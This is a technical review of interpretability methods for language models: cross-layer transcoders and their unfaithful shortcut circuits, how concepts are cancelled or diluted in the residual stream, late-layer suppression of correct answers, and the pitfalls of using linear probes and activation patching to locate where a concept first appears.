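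Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest CLT replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. The CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an average of 88 active features per token. For Haiku, the figures were 21.7% and 235.

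To study a single prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back in and hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. These steps guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is correct. To test the graph, they ablated every feature in it on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The effects had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted.

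They also perturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The changes then diverged considerably over further layers, especially in size. So the graphs are better at predicting an intervention's effects soon after it than many layers later.

These checks are weaker evidence of where a feature originates than one might expect. When Ameisen and colleagues ablate a CLT feature, they remove the writes that the CLT attributes to it over a chosen range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed. In the invented example, removing "French" from layers 1 to 4 would suppress "say a French word" even if layer 3 had detected French independently. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such an experiment is almost certain to confirm direct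 edges, and that the real test is whether subsequent features change as predicted.

### The incentive to skip a step

A CLT can usefully combine four copies of "French", but it can also combine steps that are different. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training objective encourages this, and demonstrates it in a small network whose workings are known because its weights were set by hand.

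The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1. It determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If both pairs differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, one of $g$ and $h$ is 1, and the answer $i$ is 1. Otherwise $i$ is 0.

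With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The resulting graph connects the inputs directly to $i$, although the network computes $i$ from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

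Even if the shortcut always gives the right answer, it makes wrong predictions about interventions. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$ and $g$ are both 1. If we delete $e$ between the layers, the real network computes ReLU(1 − 1), so the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the CLT, the first-layer features still write 1, because they read only the original inputs.

The penalty explains this incentive because it is lower for one early feature than for two separate ones. Suppose two steps each write a vector of length 1, and set $c$ and the activations to 1. Ignoring $\lambda$, the total penalty for two features is $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$. A single early feature that writes both vectors has a joint decoder norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is $\tanh(1.41) = 0.89$. The researchers suggest summing the norms at each layer instead, as in the original crosscoder penalty, but inside the same tanh function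 the single feature's penalty would still be only $\tanh(2) = 0.96$. This may be why someone who tried summing the norms in CLTs for Qwen 3 reported informally that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Another suggestion, to let each feature write only to the next few layers, would at least prevent the longest shortcuts.

It is less clear how often this happens in language models. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would legitimate merging, because a CLT attributes a signal to the layer where a feature first reads it, not to the layers that amplify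 it.

The same researchers studied how Gemma predicts the word "sell" in a well-known software licence. Separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. The suppression results are evidence that the model uses a more general mechanism too, but the researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right and the separate transcoders wrong.

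Separate transcoders can learn mechanisms that the network doesn't use. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each input independently. When one repeated example made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature for that example, although the network treated it like any other. Penalising differences between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the network mostly fixed the problem. So a disagreement between a CLT and separate transcoders is a reason to investigate, but doesn't show which is correct.

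### Can a linear path take over the relays?

A skip transcoder, described in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), adds an affine path from the MLP's input to its output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}x.$$

If an MLP strengthens every incoming signal by a tenth, the matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can reproduce this without any sparse features, for example by adding 0.3 to a French signal of strength 3. The matrix can also carry signals that the MLP only rotates, as in the dictionaries of McDougall and colleagues.

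However, linear processing is not always a relay. A matrix can turn the direction for "Paris" into the direction for "France", and the skip path would then hide a new inference. Some relays are also nonlinear. For example, an MLP might strengthen "French" only in recipes, and the transcoder would need a feature for that.

In principle, skip paths could offer much of what a CLT does with less compute. Once a feature writes $d$ to the stream, the skip path at the next layer adds $W_{\text{skip}}d$, as if the feature had a second decoder there. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 in a 2025 replication by five research groups. They used the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces to input tokens instead of to errors. Skip paths reduced reconstruction error but generally didn't improve this score. They improved it somewhat in Llama 3.2 1B, though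 less than a CLT did.

The groups suspect that skip paths carry forward errors from earlier layers. They also ask why skip transcoders do worse than CLTs if a CLT's cross-layer writes only represent linear propagation. Some of those writes may be shortcuts through nonlinear steps, which a linear path could not reproduce.

### A test on a known circuit

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed in 2023 that, depending on the starting year, particular MLP neurons raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests whether a CLT recovers this mechanism. The CLT has 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active per token, and matches the model's top token 59% of the time.

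The CLT found relevant features without a search designed for the task. One at layer 9 was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. But the feature with the most influence on 18, one of the likely answers, promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after a starting year of 90. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, and also responded to phrases such as "pros and cons". The known neurons depended more consistently on the starting year.

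Some of the difference may come from the method. Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think that sparse training favours narrow features. The comparison shows that the CLT finds features with roughly the right function, but it doesn't test whether the CLT assigns them to the right layers. Goodfire measured a feature's effect on each year by adding up its writes at all layers from its own onwards, so the result doesn't depend on which layer did the writing.

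### Evidence of origin

A CLT feature that reads layer 6 may be responding to a concept that an earlier layer wrote. Showing that the MLP at layer 6 computes "French" first requires finding a French signal in the MLP's actual output, in a direction that later layers read.

A linear probe can't show which layer computed a feature. In the hand-built network, $e+f+g+h$ is 2 when the answer is yes and at most 1 otherwise, so a probe can read the answer after the first layer, before the network has written it. More generally, any ReLU neuron becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so a linear probe on those inputs could already detect whatever makes it active.

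Interventions are more informative. If the MLP at layer 6 still writes "French" after one removes the French signal from its input, it isn't just relaying that signal. Deleting only what the MLP wrote and letting the later layers run normally can then show whether they depend on it. For a suspected two-step computation, one can delete the intermediate result, as with $e$ above. A backup elsewhere in the model could hide the effect of any single deletion.

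It also helps if the feature corresponds to a part of the original model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) identifies "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of one MLP neuron. It reports that these features reproduced the MLP's Jacobian much better than other features did. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9% of the rest.

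A neuron can also relay a concept, so a match between a feature and a neuron doesn't prove that the layer computed the concept. But it ties the feature to something that exists in the model at that layer. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features accounted for over half of transcoder activity from the middle of the model onwards, but almost none in the early layers. This evidence is therefore weakest for the early layers, where CLT graphs place the origins of most of their features.

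## How do concepts disappear?

Researchers write that models "erase", "forget" or "suppress" concepts, and they use these words for at least four different events. In cancellation, a later component writes the negative of a concept's signal and so removes it from the stream. In dilution, the signal keeps its length while the stream around it grows. In rotation, which is drift as a fixed probe sees it, the signal moves to a direction that the probe doesn't read. In loss of influence, the signal stays where it was, but the output no longer depends on it. A few measurements can tell these apart:

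| | Raw reading along the old direction | Same reading after normalisation | New probe at the later layer | Effect of deleting the signal there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Falls | Falls | Fails, unless there is another copy | None, as little is left to delete |
| Dilution | Unchanged | Falls | Usually works | Smaller than before |
| Rotation | Falls | Falls | Works | Large, but only in the new direction |
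| Loss of influence | Unchanged | Unchanged | Works | None |

If a new probe works, the concept is still there, but if it fails, the concept may be gone or may be in a form that a linear probe can't read. A concept can also come back, as the language of a text does in some models after fading in the middle layers. To confirm a cancellation, researchers have to find the component responsible, hide the signal from it, and check that the signal then survives. To test for loss of influence, they delete the signal at successive layers and look for the point where deleting it no longer changes the output. Deletion can also have no effect because there is a backup copy elsewhere in the stream.

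Two of these can happen at once. Layer 2 of the invented four-layer model cancels the old French signal and writes a new one, so the concept rotates.

### Heads that cancel earlier writes

The clearest example of cancellation is still the one that Janiak and colleagues found in 2023 in a small model, where six of the third layer's eight heads cancel what a first-layer head added to the residual stream. Together they remove a median of 91% of it, but the middle half of cases ranges from 70% to 113%, so they often remove too little or too much. A possible reason, given in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), is that a layer that reads only the normalised stream can match the stream's length on average but not at each token.

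Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates one component's contribution to the prediction by multiplying its output by the unembedding. It gave a misleading result for a first-layer head because later heads cancelled much of that head's output. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method indicated that the head favoured "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then gave the head unrelated text as input, and its apparent contribution hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to choose "bottom".

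The third layer does remove the vector that the head wrote, but Janiak and colleagues did not train a probe to test whether the information in it was also gone. Second-layer components could have read the head's output before the third layer cancelled it, and written that information somewhere else.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 small that cancels predictions. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. The head, in the eleventh of twelve layers, attends back to "love" and lowers its score. This copy suppression makes "war" more likely. Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except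 copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

The head writes only at the position where the model is about to predict a word. It leaves the stream at the earlier "love" unchanged, and the experiment doesn't test whether the concept of love becomes harder to read at the later position.

Suppression can also make ablation understate a head's effect. Suppose one head raises the score of "John" by 3, and a later head lowers it by 1 in response. Deleting the first head lowers the score by only 2, because the later head then has nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured this in a task where GPT-2 small has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. When they removed the three main heads that copy the correct name, later heads made up for part of the loss, and two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of that compensation.

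*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows suppressing heads through training in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Replacing the selected head in the trained models reduced the correct answer's lead by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59 logits, respectively. The models still got 78%, 90% and 99% of forced choices right, so other components must help. Moving the trained head's weights into each model's worst-performing early checkpoint closed 35% to 68% of the gap to the trained model.

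### A fixed signal in a growing stream

Suppose normalisation rescales a stream of 400 numbers to a length of 20. At an early layer, the stream already has that length, and the signal for French has a length of 2. Later layers don't change the signal, but by a late layer the stream is ten times as long, so normalisation shrinks the signal to a length of 0.2.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
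| Length of the stream | 20 | 200 |
| French signal before normalisation | 2 | 2 |
| French signal after normalisation | 2 | 0.2 |
| Spread of other content along the French direction, before normalisation | 1 | 10 |
| AUROC of the reading | 0.92 | 0.56 |

The last two rows assume that the rest of the stream varies from text to text and spreads evenly over all 400 dimensions. A vector of length 200 then has a typical component of $200/\sqrt{400} = 10$ along any one direction, which is large enough to hide a signal of 2.

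If the new content is instead at right angles to the French direction, the spread stays at 1 and the AUROC stays at 0.92. Normalisation divides the signal and the spread by the same amount, and a later layer could recover the original strength with weights ten times as large. So growth alone weakens a signal, but the signal becomes less informative only if the new content varies along the same direction.

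At GPT2-XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, the stream would take about 52 layers to become ten times as long, slightly more than the model has. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* explains that streams grow because adding updates lengthens them, unless the updates systematically point against the stream. Updates that point partly along the stream have a much larger effect. An update a tenth as long as the stream lengthens it by 0.5% if the two are at right angles, but by 4.4% if their cosine is 0.4. This growth can happen without serving any purpose, which weakens the idea that models lengthen the stream to get rid of old information.

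Model designers now try to control the growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls it well known in models that normalise each layer's input, and lists remedies such as normalising each layer's output as well. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the sum of all attention and MLP outputs so far by the square root of their number. After 100 outputs, a signal from the first one that no later output has altered is a tenth of its original length, and a probe on the raw stream would show it fading. But the division shrinks everything in the stream equally, so it doesn't change what the next layer receives after normalisation.

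### Do models lose the pieces of words?

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes for "Star" and "Wars" became much less accurate within the early layers. The same happened at the last token of words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern", but not at other tokens. The researchers suggest that the models overwrite information about the individual tokens while forming a representation of the whole name or word.

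They used the drop between layers 1 and 9 to search for sequences that the models treat as units. In 500 Wikipedia articles, they found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, 45% of which were multi-token names or words. For Llama-3-8b they found about 900, and only 5% were. Some of the other sequences were also plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but the search missed nearly all the multi-token names and words in the articles.

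The drop in accuracy means that the probes failed to read the information, which may still be there. Feucht and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same layer, so ordinary drift between layers can't explain the drop. But they trained the probes on a random sample of text and did not retrain them on the last tokens of names and words. If a model stores "Star" in one direction at most positions and in another at the end of a name, such a probe will mostly learn the first direction and fail at the end of the name. The researchers found no sign that an imbalance in the training data caused the drop. A better check would be to train probes only on those last tokens and test them on names left out of the training data.

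Later work supports the idea that a whole replaces its parts. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) split single-token words such as "cats" into two tokens, "ca" and "ts", and tested whether the state at "ts" came to resemble the state for "cats". The match improved after layer 4, peaked in the middle layers and then declined. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gave models text one character at a time and found that the models reconstructed the usual words internally. Removing the reconstructed words from the residual stream made the models worse at the task, so the models were using those words.

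The tokenizer splits "northeastern" the same way each time, so once a model has identified the word, the pieces follow from it. In that sense the model need not lose any information, even if a linear probe can no longer read the pieces. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the last token of each word, in other models, to read how often a given letter occurs in the whole word. On words not seen in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers. At least some information about a word's spelling is therefore still linearly available where token erasure seems to occur. It may come from the pieces themselves or from what the model has learned about the word.

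### Right answers that don't reach the output

In the last layers, readouts turn into next-token predictions, and a concept that was prominent in earlier readouts can disappear from them even if nothing has removed it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied a case where the dropped concept is the right answer in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task with the labels consistently swapped, then a new item to classify. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the model's accuracy after these examples with its accuracy after correctly labelled ones. In GPT-J, the two accuracies were similar until layers 13 and 14, where they diverged on nearly all the datasets.

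When GPT-J was given examples with swapped labels, its average accuracy was 37.4%. Zeroing all the layers after the sixteenth raised it to 47.7%. Zeroing only the attention heads in those layers worked as well, while zeroing only the MLPs had almost no effect. Removing just five heads closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between correctly labeled and swapped examples. These heads attend to the false labels of similar examples and, in a toy task, raised the false label's score by 6.5 logits more than the true one's. So late heads promote a false answer that outscores the true one, and there is no sign that anything deletes the true answer.

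The size of the effect varies. Zeroing late layers gained only 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points, but in Llama 2 7B the readout after 19 layers beat the final one on all 14 datasets. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens and saw the same pattern in other models. But *Wrong Before Right* (2026) describes aligned models whose middle layers favour a wrong answer that later layers correct. Weakening the late layers exposed errors mainly on items the middle layers had got wrong, although a test on everyday stories gave mixed results.

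Letter counting seems to be a purer case of suppression, since the prompt contains no false answers to copy. Datta and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models questions such as how many times "p" occurs in "apple". The answers were always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1. In that model, probes could read the letter count with over 90% accuracy from individual tokens in the early layers, and with over 80% from the last token of the word. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, their accuracy was below 80%. Some of the information seems to be lost, or to become harder to read, between the word and the end of the prompt.

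The researchers then used the logit lens on wrong answers to measure the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention by 9 and its MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Copying activations between prompts also pointed to a harmful attention head in Qwen. Its depth is uncertain because Datta and colleagues place it in the final layer but number that layer 32, while the model has 36 layers.

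Datta and colleagues call these components suppressive, but the gap in probability between the wrong and correct answers can widen without any component lowering the correct answer's logit. If the correct answer's logit rises from 2 to 3 while the wrong one's rises from 2 to 6, the gap grows from 0 to about 0.9, counting only these two answers. They also did not remove the components to test whether the correct answer emerges without them.

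Three other groups did intervene on late MLPs, in related counting tasks. Venkatesh (2026) asked models how often a word was repeated in a list (*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*). Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked how many items were in lists of different words (*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*). Bai and Mehrotra studied two models with around 30 billion parameters (*Count Me If You Can*).

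| Work and model | Change to late MLPs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh, Llama-3.2-1B | Set one MLP's output to zero | Wrong at all six lengths, including one that the intact model got right |
| Venkatesh, Llama-3.2-3B | Replace one MLP's output with an average | Within one of the true count at all six lengths |
| Ait Hou and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | Multiply one MLP's output by −0.5 | Corrected 20–25% of errors on lists of odd length |
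| Ait Hou and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B | The same | Corrected about 5% |
| Bai and Mehrotra, two models | Suppress late MLP blocks | Accuracy on high counts up by as much as 20% |

In Llama-3.2-3B, when the list had ten words, the logit lens showed 10 before the MLP and 14 after it. The MLP seems to have overwritten a correct answer, and the ablation supports this reading, though with only one prompt per length. In the 1B model, the lens showed 12 before the MLP and 8 after it for every list length from 8 to 15. The MLP replaced one wrong answer with another, which may be why removing it didn't uncover the right one. These MLPs are not simply sources of error. When Ait Hou and colleagues applied their change to Qwen's correct answers as well as its mistakes, it fixed 84 answers and broke 182.

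The probes in these experiments are weaker evidence of counting than they seem. Venkatesh's probe predicted the count almost perfectly from Llama-3.2-1B's residual stream at every layer after the embeddings, but each extra word in those prompts also made the prompt one token longer. The probe may have been detecting the prompt's length, which the model could represent without counting anything.

Alternatively, the model may have the count but never convert it into an answer. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found that the directions from which probes read counts had cosines of at most 0.032 with the unembedding's rows for digits, about as close to perpendicular as random directions would be. A count stored this way barely affects the digits' scores, so late layers have no correct answer to suppress. Sunnam and colleagues report a similar mismatch in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*,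 and improved single-digit counting by up to 80% in six models by adjusting only the unembedding. But each row of the unembedding is a linear readout of the final state, so training it to count is much like training a probe and attaching it to the output. The improvement confirms that the count is linearly available at the last layer, which the probes had already shown, but it doesn't show whether the original model ever used the count.

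## How can one tell where a concept first becomes available?

To say that a layer cancelled or overwrote a concept, one has to know that the concept was there before. Researchers usually find out by training a linear probe at every layer and plotting its score on new texts against depth. They then pick a point on the curve as the onset. Suppose probes for French give these scores in a model with seven layers:

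| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If the onset is defined as the first layer with a score above 0.60, French appears at layer 3. If it is the first layer to score at least 0.73, halfway from chance to the peak, layer 3 falls just short and French appears at layer 4. If it is the first layer within one point (0.01) of the peak, French appears at layer 5. Depending on the definition, the onset on the same curve is at a relative depth of 0.43, 0.57 or 0.71.

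A fixed threshold stays the same however high the curve goes. The halfway rule adjusts for the peak, but for a concept that peaks at 0.60 it requires a score of only 0.55, which a probe can reach by luck. With the near-peak rule, tiny differences between the highest scores can change the onset. If layer 7 scored 0.97 instead of 0.96, the onset would move from layer 5 to layer 6.

Some researchers summarise the whole curve instead. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) averages the layer numbers, weighting each by the probe's accuracy at that layer. With AUROC as the weight, this gives 4.44 for the French curve. A concept that stays at 0.50 through layer 6 and jumps to 0.96 at layer 7 gets 4.35, slightly earlier, because scores at chance level also count. Subtracting 0.50 from every score first gives 5.2 for the French curve and 7 for the other concept. *How Do Linear Probes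 Emerge?* (2026) makes a similar correction by subtracting the score at layer 0.

### The layers and the readout

The spacing of the tested layers limits how early a measured onset can be. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen2.5 models and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answers would disagree more than usual. Their planned test covered five depths and defined the onset as the first depth where the AUROC was at least 0.65. On average, the onset came 13.6 percentage points of depth later for mathematics than for factual questions, but each onset could only be at 25%, 50% or 75% depth.

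They then tested 21 depths and required two consecutive scores of at least 0.65. The gap grew to 21.3 points. In nine of the 11 combinations of model and factual dataset, the onset was now at a depth of 5%, which is the first or second layer. They designed this second test after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

Researchers even number layers differently. Henry calls the output of the first layer "layer 0", while others use that name for the embeddings.

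The readout can also change the shape of the curve. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as countries and sports. At each layer, Rana averaged the states of training questions to which the model gave the same answer, then checked how often a new question's state was closest to the average for its own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, so the halfway rule puts the onset at layer 15. But some information was available before the jump, since 32% is already above the 6–8% that shuffled answers gave across the models and the 11–18% that the question's spelling alone gave. Rana also notes that trained classifiers show no such jump.

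### Concept or wording?

A probe can pick up any difference between its two groups of texts, so a simple check is to train a classifier on the words instead of the model's activations. In nine of Ghosh and colleagues' 11 factual cases, such a classifier did at least as well as the probe at its onset. The early onsets are therefore not evidence that the first layers had computed anything about how consistently the model would answer.

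Classifiers that use only the words of a text often do well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that they detect toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) with AUROCs of 0.90–0.98. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) separated reasoning problems from factual questions with a score of 0.991 using words and 1.000 using probes. In an earlier version of the dataset, text length alone gave 0.994. Henry found that the earliest onsets were concentrated in concepts with strong word cues, such as credibility.

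In other cases, a probe on a later layer clearly does better than the text alone. When *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tried to identify ten emotions in text, accuracy was 54.6% from the words, 54.5% from a probe on the embeddings and 63.6% from a probe at layer 11. To measure this gain, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, scores each probe by its margin over the best of four text-only classifiers. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly, the margin was only 2.4 points, which is within the variation between test folds.

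A concept can be present even if the probe doesn't beat the word-only baseline. French text, for example, can largely be identified from its words, and a model can represent that it is French from the first layer. The baseline matters when someone claims that a layer has computed more than can be predicted from the words alone.

Probe accuracy that rises smoothly with depth can still reflect a confound. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive problems in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40. But each kind of problem came from a different dataset with its own format, and when the researchers removed the linear effects of dataset, number of options and response length, accuracy fell to chance. Because dataset and kind of reasoning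 matched perfectly, removing the effects of one would have removed those of the other even if the model represented both. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the probe detected only format.

Matched pairs reduce the problem because the two groups share their topic, length and format. For a truth probe, one could pair "The Louvre is in Paris" with "The Louvre is in Rome". Testing on an unseen dataset also helps, because accidental word cues often don't carry over. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a word-only classifier on synthetic conversations, and it did much worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. Kazei tested probes that predict whether an answer would be right. When moved between three datasets, the probes on Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome,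 while those on the Qwen and Gemma models lost most of theirs.

### Position and probe capacity

An onset applies to one token position. A concept may be readable early on at the word that expresses it, but only much later at the last token of the prompt, once attention brings it there. Ghosh and colleagues checked for errors by probing the embedding of the last token. This embedding contains no computation about the question, so the probe should score near 0.50, and they dropped one case where it scored 0.634.

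If the examples come from different positions, a probe may detect the position instead of the concept. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested for this by shuffling the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they detected more than position.

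Shuffling of this kind descends from the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then gave every word a random but fixed tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

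| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The neural network gains almost nothing on the real task but memorises far more. Layer 1 also has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than layer 2, and its accuracy may be higher only because word identity is easier to read there. The model was ELMo, an older design that isn't a transformer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. The objection is reasonable because a probe can memorise tags for words only if the representation encodes which word it is, so selectivity measures the representation as well as the probe.

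### Few examples, many layers

A linear probe can usually fit any labels when it has fewer training examples than dimensions. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive in China, using 4,096 numbers per prompt. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels reached 100% accuracy on the training prompts from layer 3 onwards, but about 50% on prompts left out of training. Probes trained on the true labels reached 73–100% on left-out prompts across eight models.

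The layer where a concept first becomes detectable can depend on the topic used to test for it. Frank trained probes with one topic left out at a time, then tested them on that topic. In Qwen3-8B, the probes classified the Tiananmen prompts perfectly by layer 3, but for Tibet their accuracy was 62.5% at layers 6–9 and levelled off at 87.5% by layer 12. Each topic had at most eight test prompts, so these differences are rough.

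A probe trained on too little data can also miss a concept that is present. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a control probe for information known to be present scored 0.394 with about 218 training examples and 0.752 with 852. A weak signal in an early layer takes more examples to detect than a strong one in a later layer, so a small dataset will tend to make a concept seem to first appear later than it does.

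Testing many layers can produce a false onset, because one layer may do well by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on shuffled labels for four models and four styles of writing. Their AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer scored above 0.60 in two of the 16 combinations of model and style, and reached 0.622 in one. A rule that places the onset at the first layer above 0.60 would have found an onset for a meaningless concept in those two cases. In the same kind of test with 1,000 examples, *To See or To Please* (2026) found no layer with a balanced accuracy above 0.53.

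Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found that choosing the best layer on the test data raised the peak score of models of brain recordings by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reran its whole procedure with shuffled labels 200 times per layer to see what scores chance alone would produce.

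### Four things "available" can mean

A concept is readable at a layer if a probe fitted there works on new texts. The probe has to be refitted at each layer because the concept's direction drifts. The direction has settled by a given layer if, from that layer on, the cosine between the directions at neighbouring layers stays above a stated value. The concept is sufficient if adding its direction produces the expected behaviour, and necessary if removing the direction stops that behaviour.

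A concept can become readable at one depth and settle into a stable direction at another. Gangloff's mathematical concepts stayed about equally readable across most of the layers while their directions kept changing. Nabi found a similar pattern when comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. The directions separating reasoning problems from factual questions in the two versions had an average cosine of only about 0.45, but newly trained probes still scored 1.00.

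A concept can be readable before changing it has any effect. Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and shifted the model's states by the difference between the average state for the right answer and the average state for the answer it gave. Before the onset, this corrected at most 1% of the answers. At 90% depth, it corrected 83–97%, while random shifts of the same length corrected 2–4%. The late shifts were large and may have written the answer almost directly. But in the smallest model, even an early shift of 44% of the state's length corrected at most 4%, so the size of the shifts doesn't explain the early failures.

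Steering can also work well before the layers where the answer becomes readable. For tasks such as giving antonyms, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) built each direction by taking the average state on prompts with examples and subtracting the average state on prompts without them. Adding these directions worked best at layers 2–8, but the logit lens showed the right answers only at layers 28–32. The added direction specifies the task, and later layers still have to find the answer. Successful steering shows that later layers can use a signal, but it doesn't show that the signal was already there in an ordinary run.

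### Activation patching

Activation patching, which Curth and colleagues used on their family stories, tests what a state contributes by copying it from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". An experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with the saved version. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "Rome" less likely, that activation affects the choice of city. The experimenter then repeats the test at other layers and positions.

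Copying a state from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results. For example, layers 5 and 9 might each write the same concept. If later layers need only one of the two outputs, restoring layer 5's output brings the answer back, but corrupting it changes nothing. If they need both, restoring layer 5's output alone does nothing, but corrupting it makes the answer wrong.

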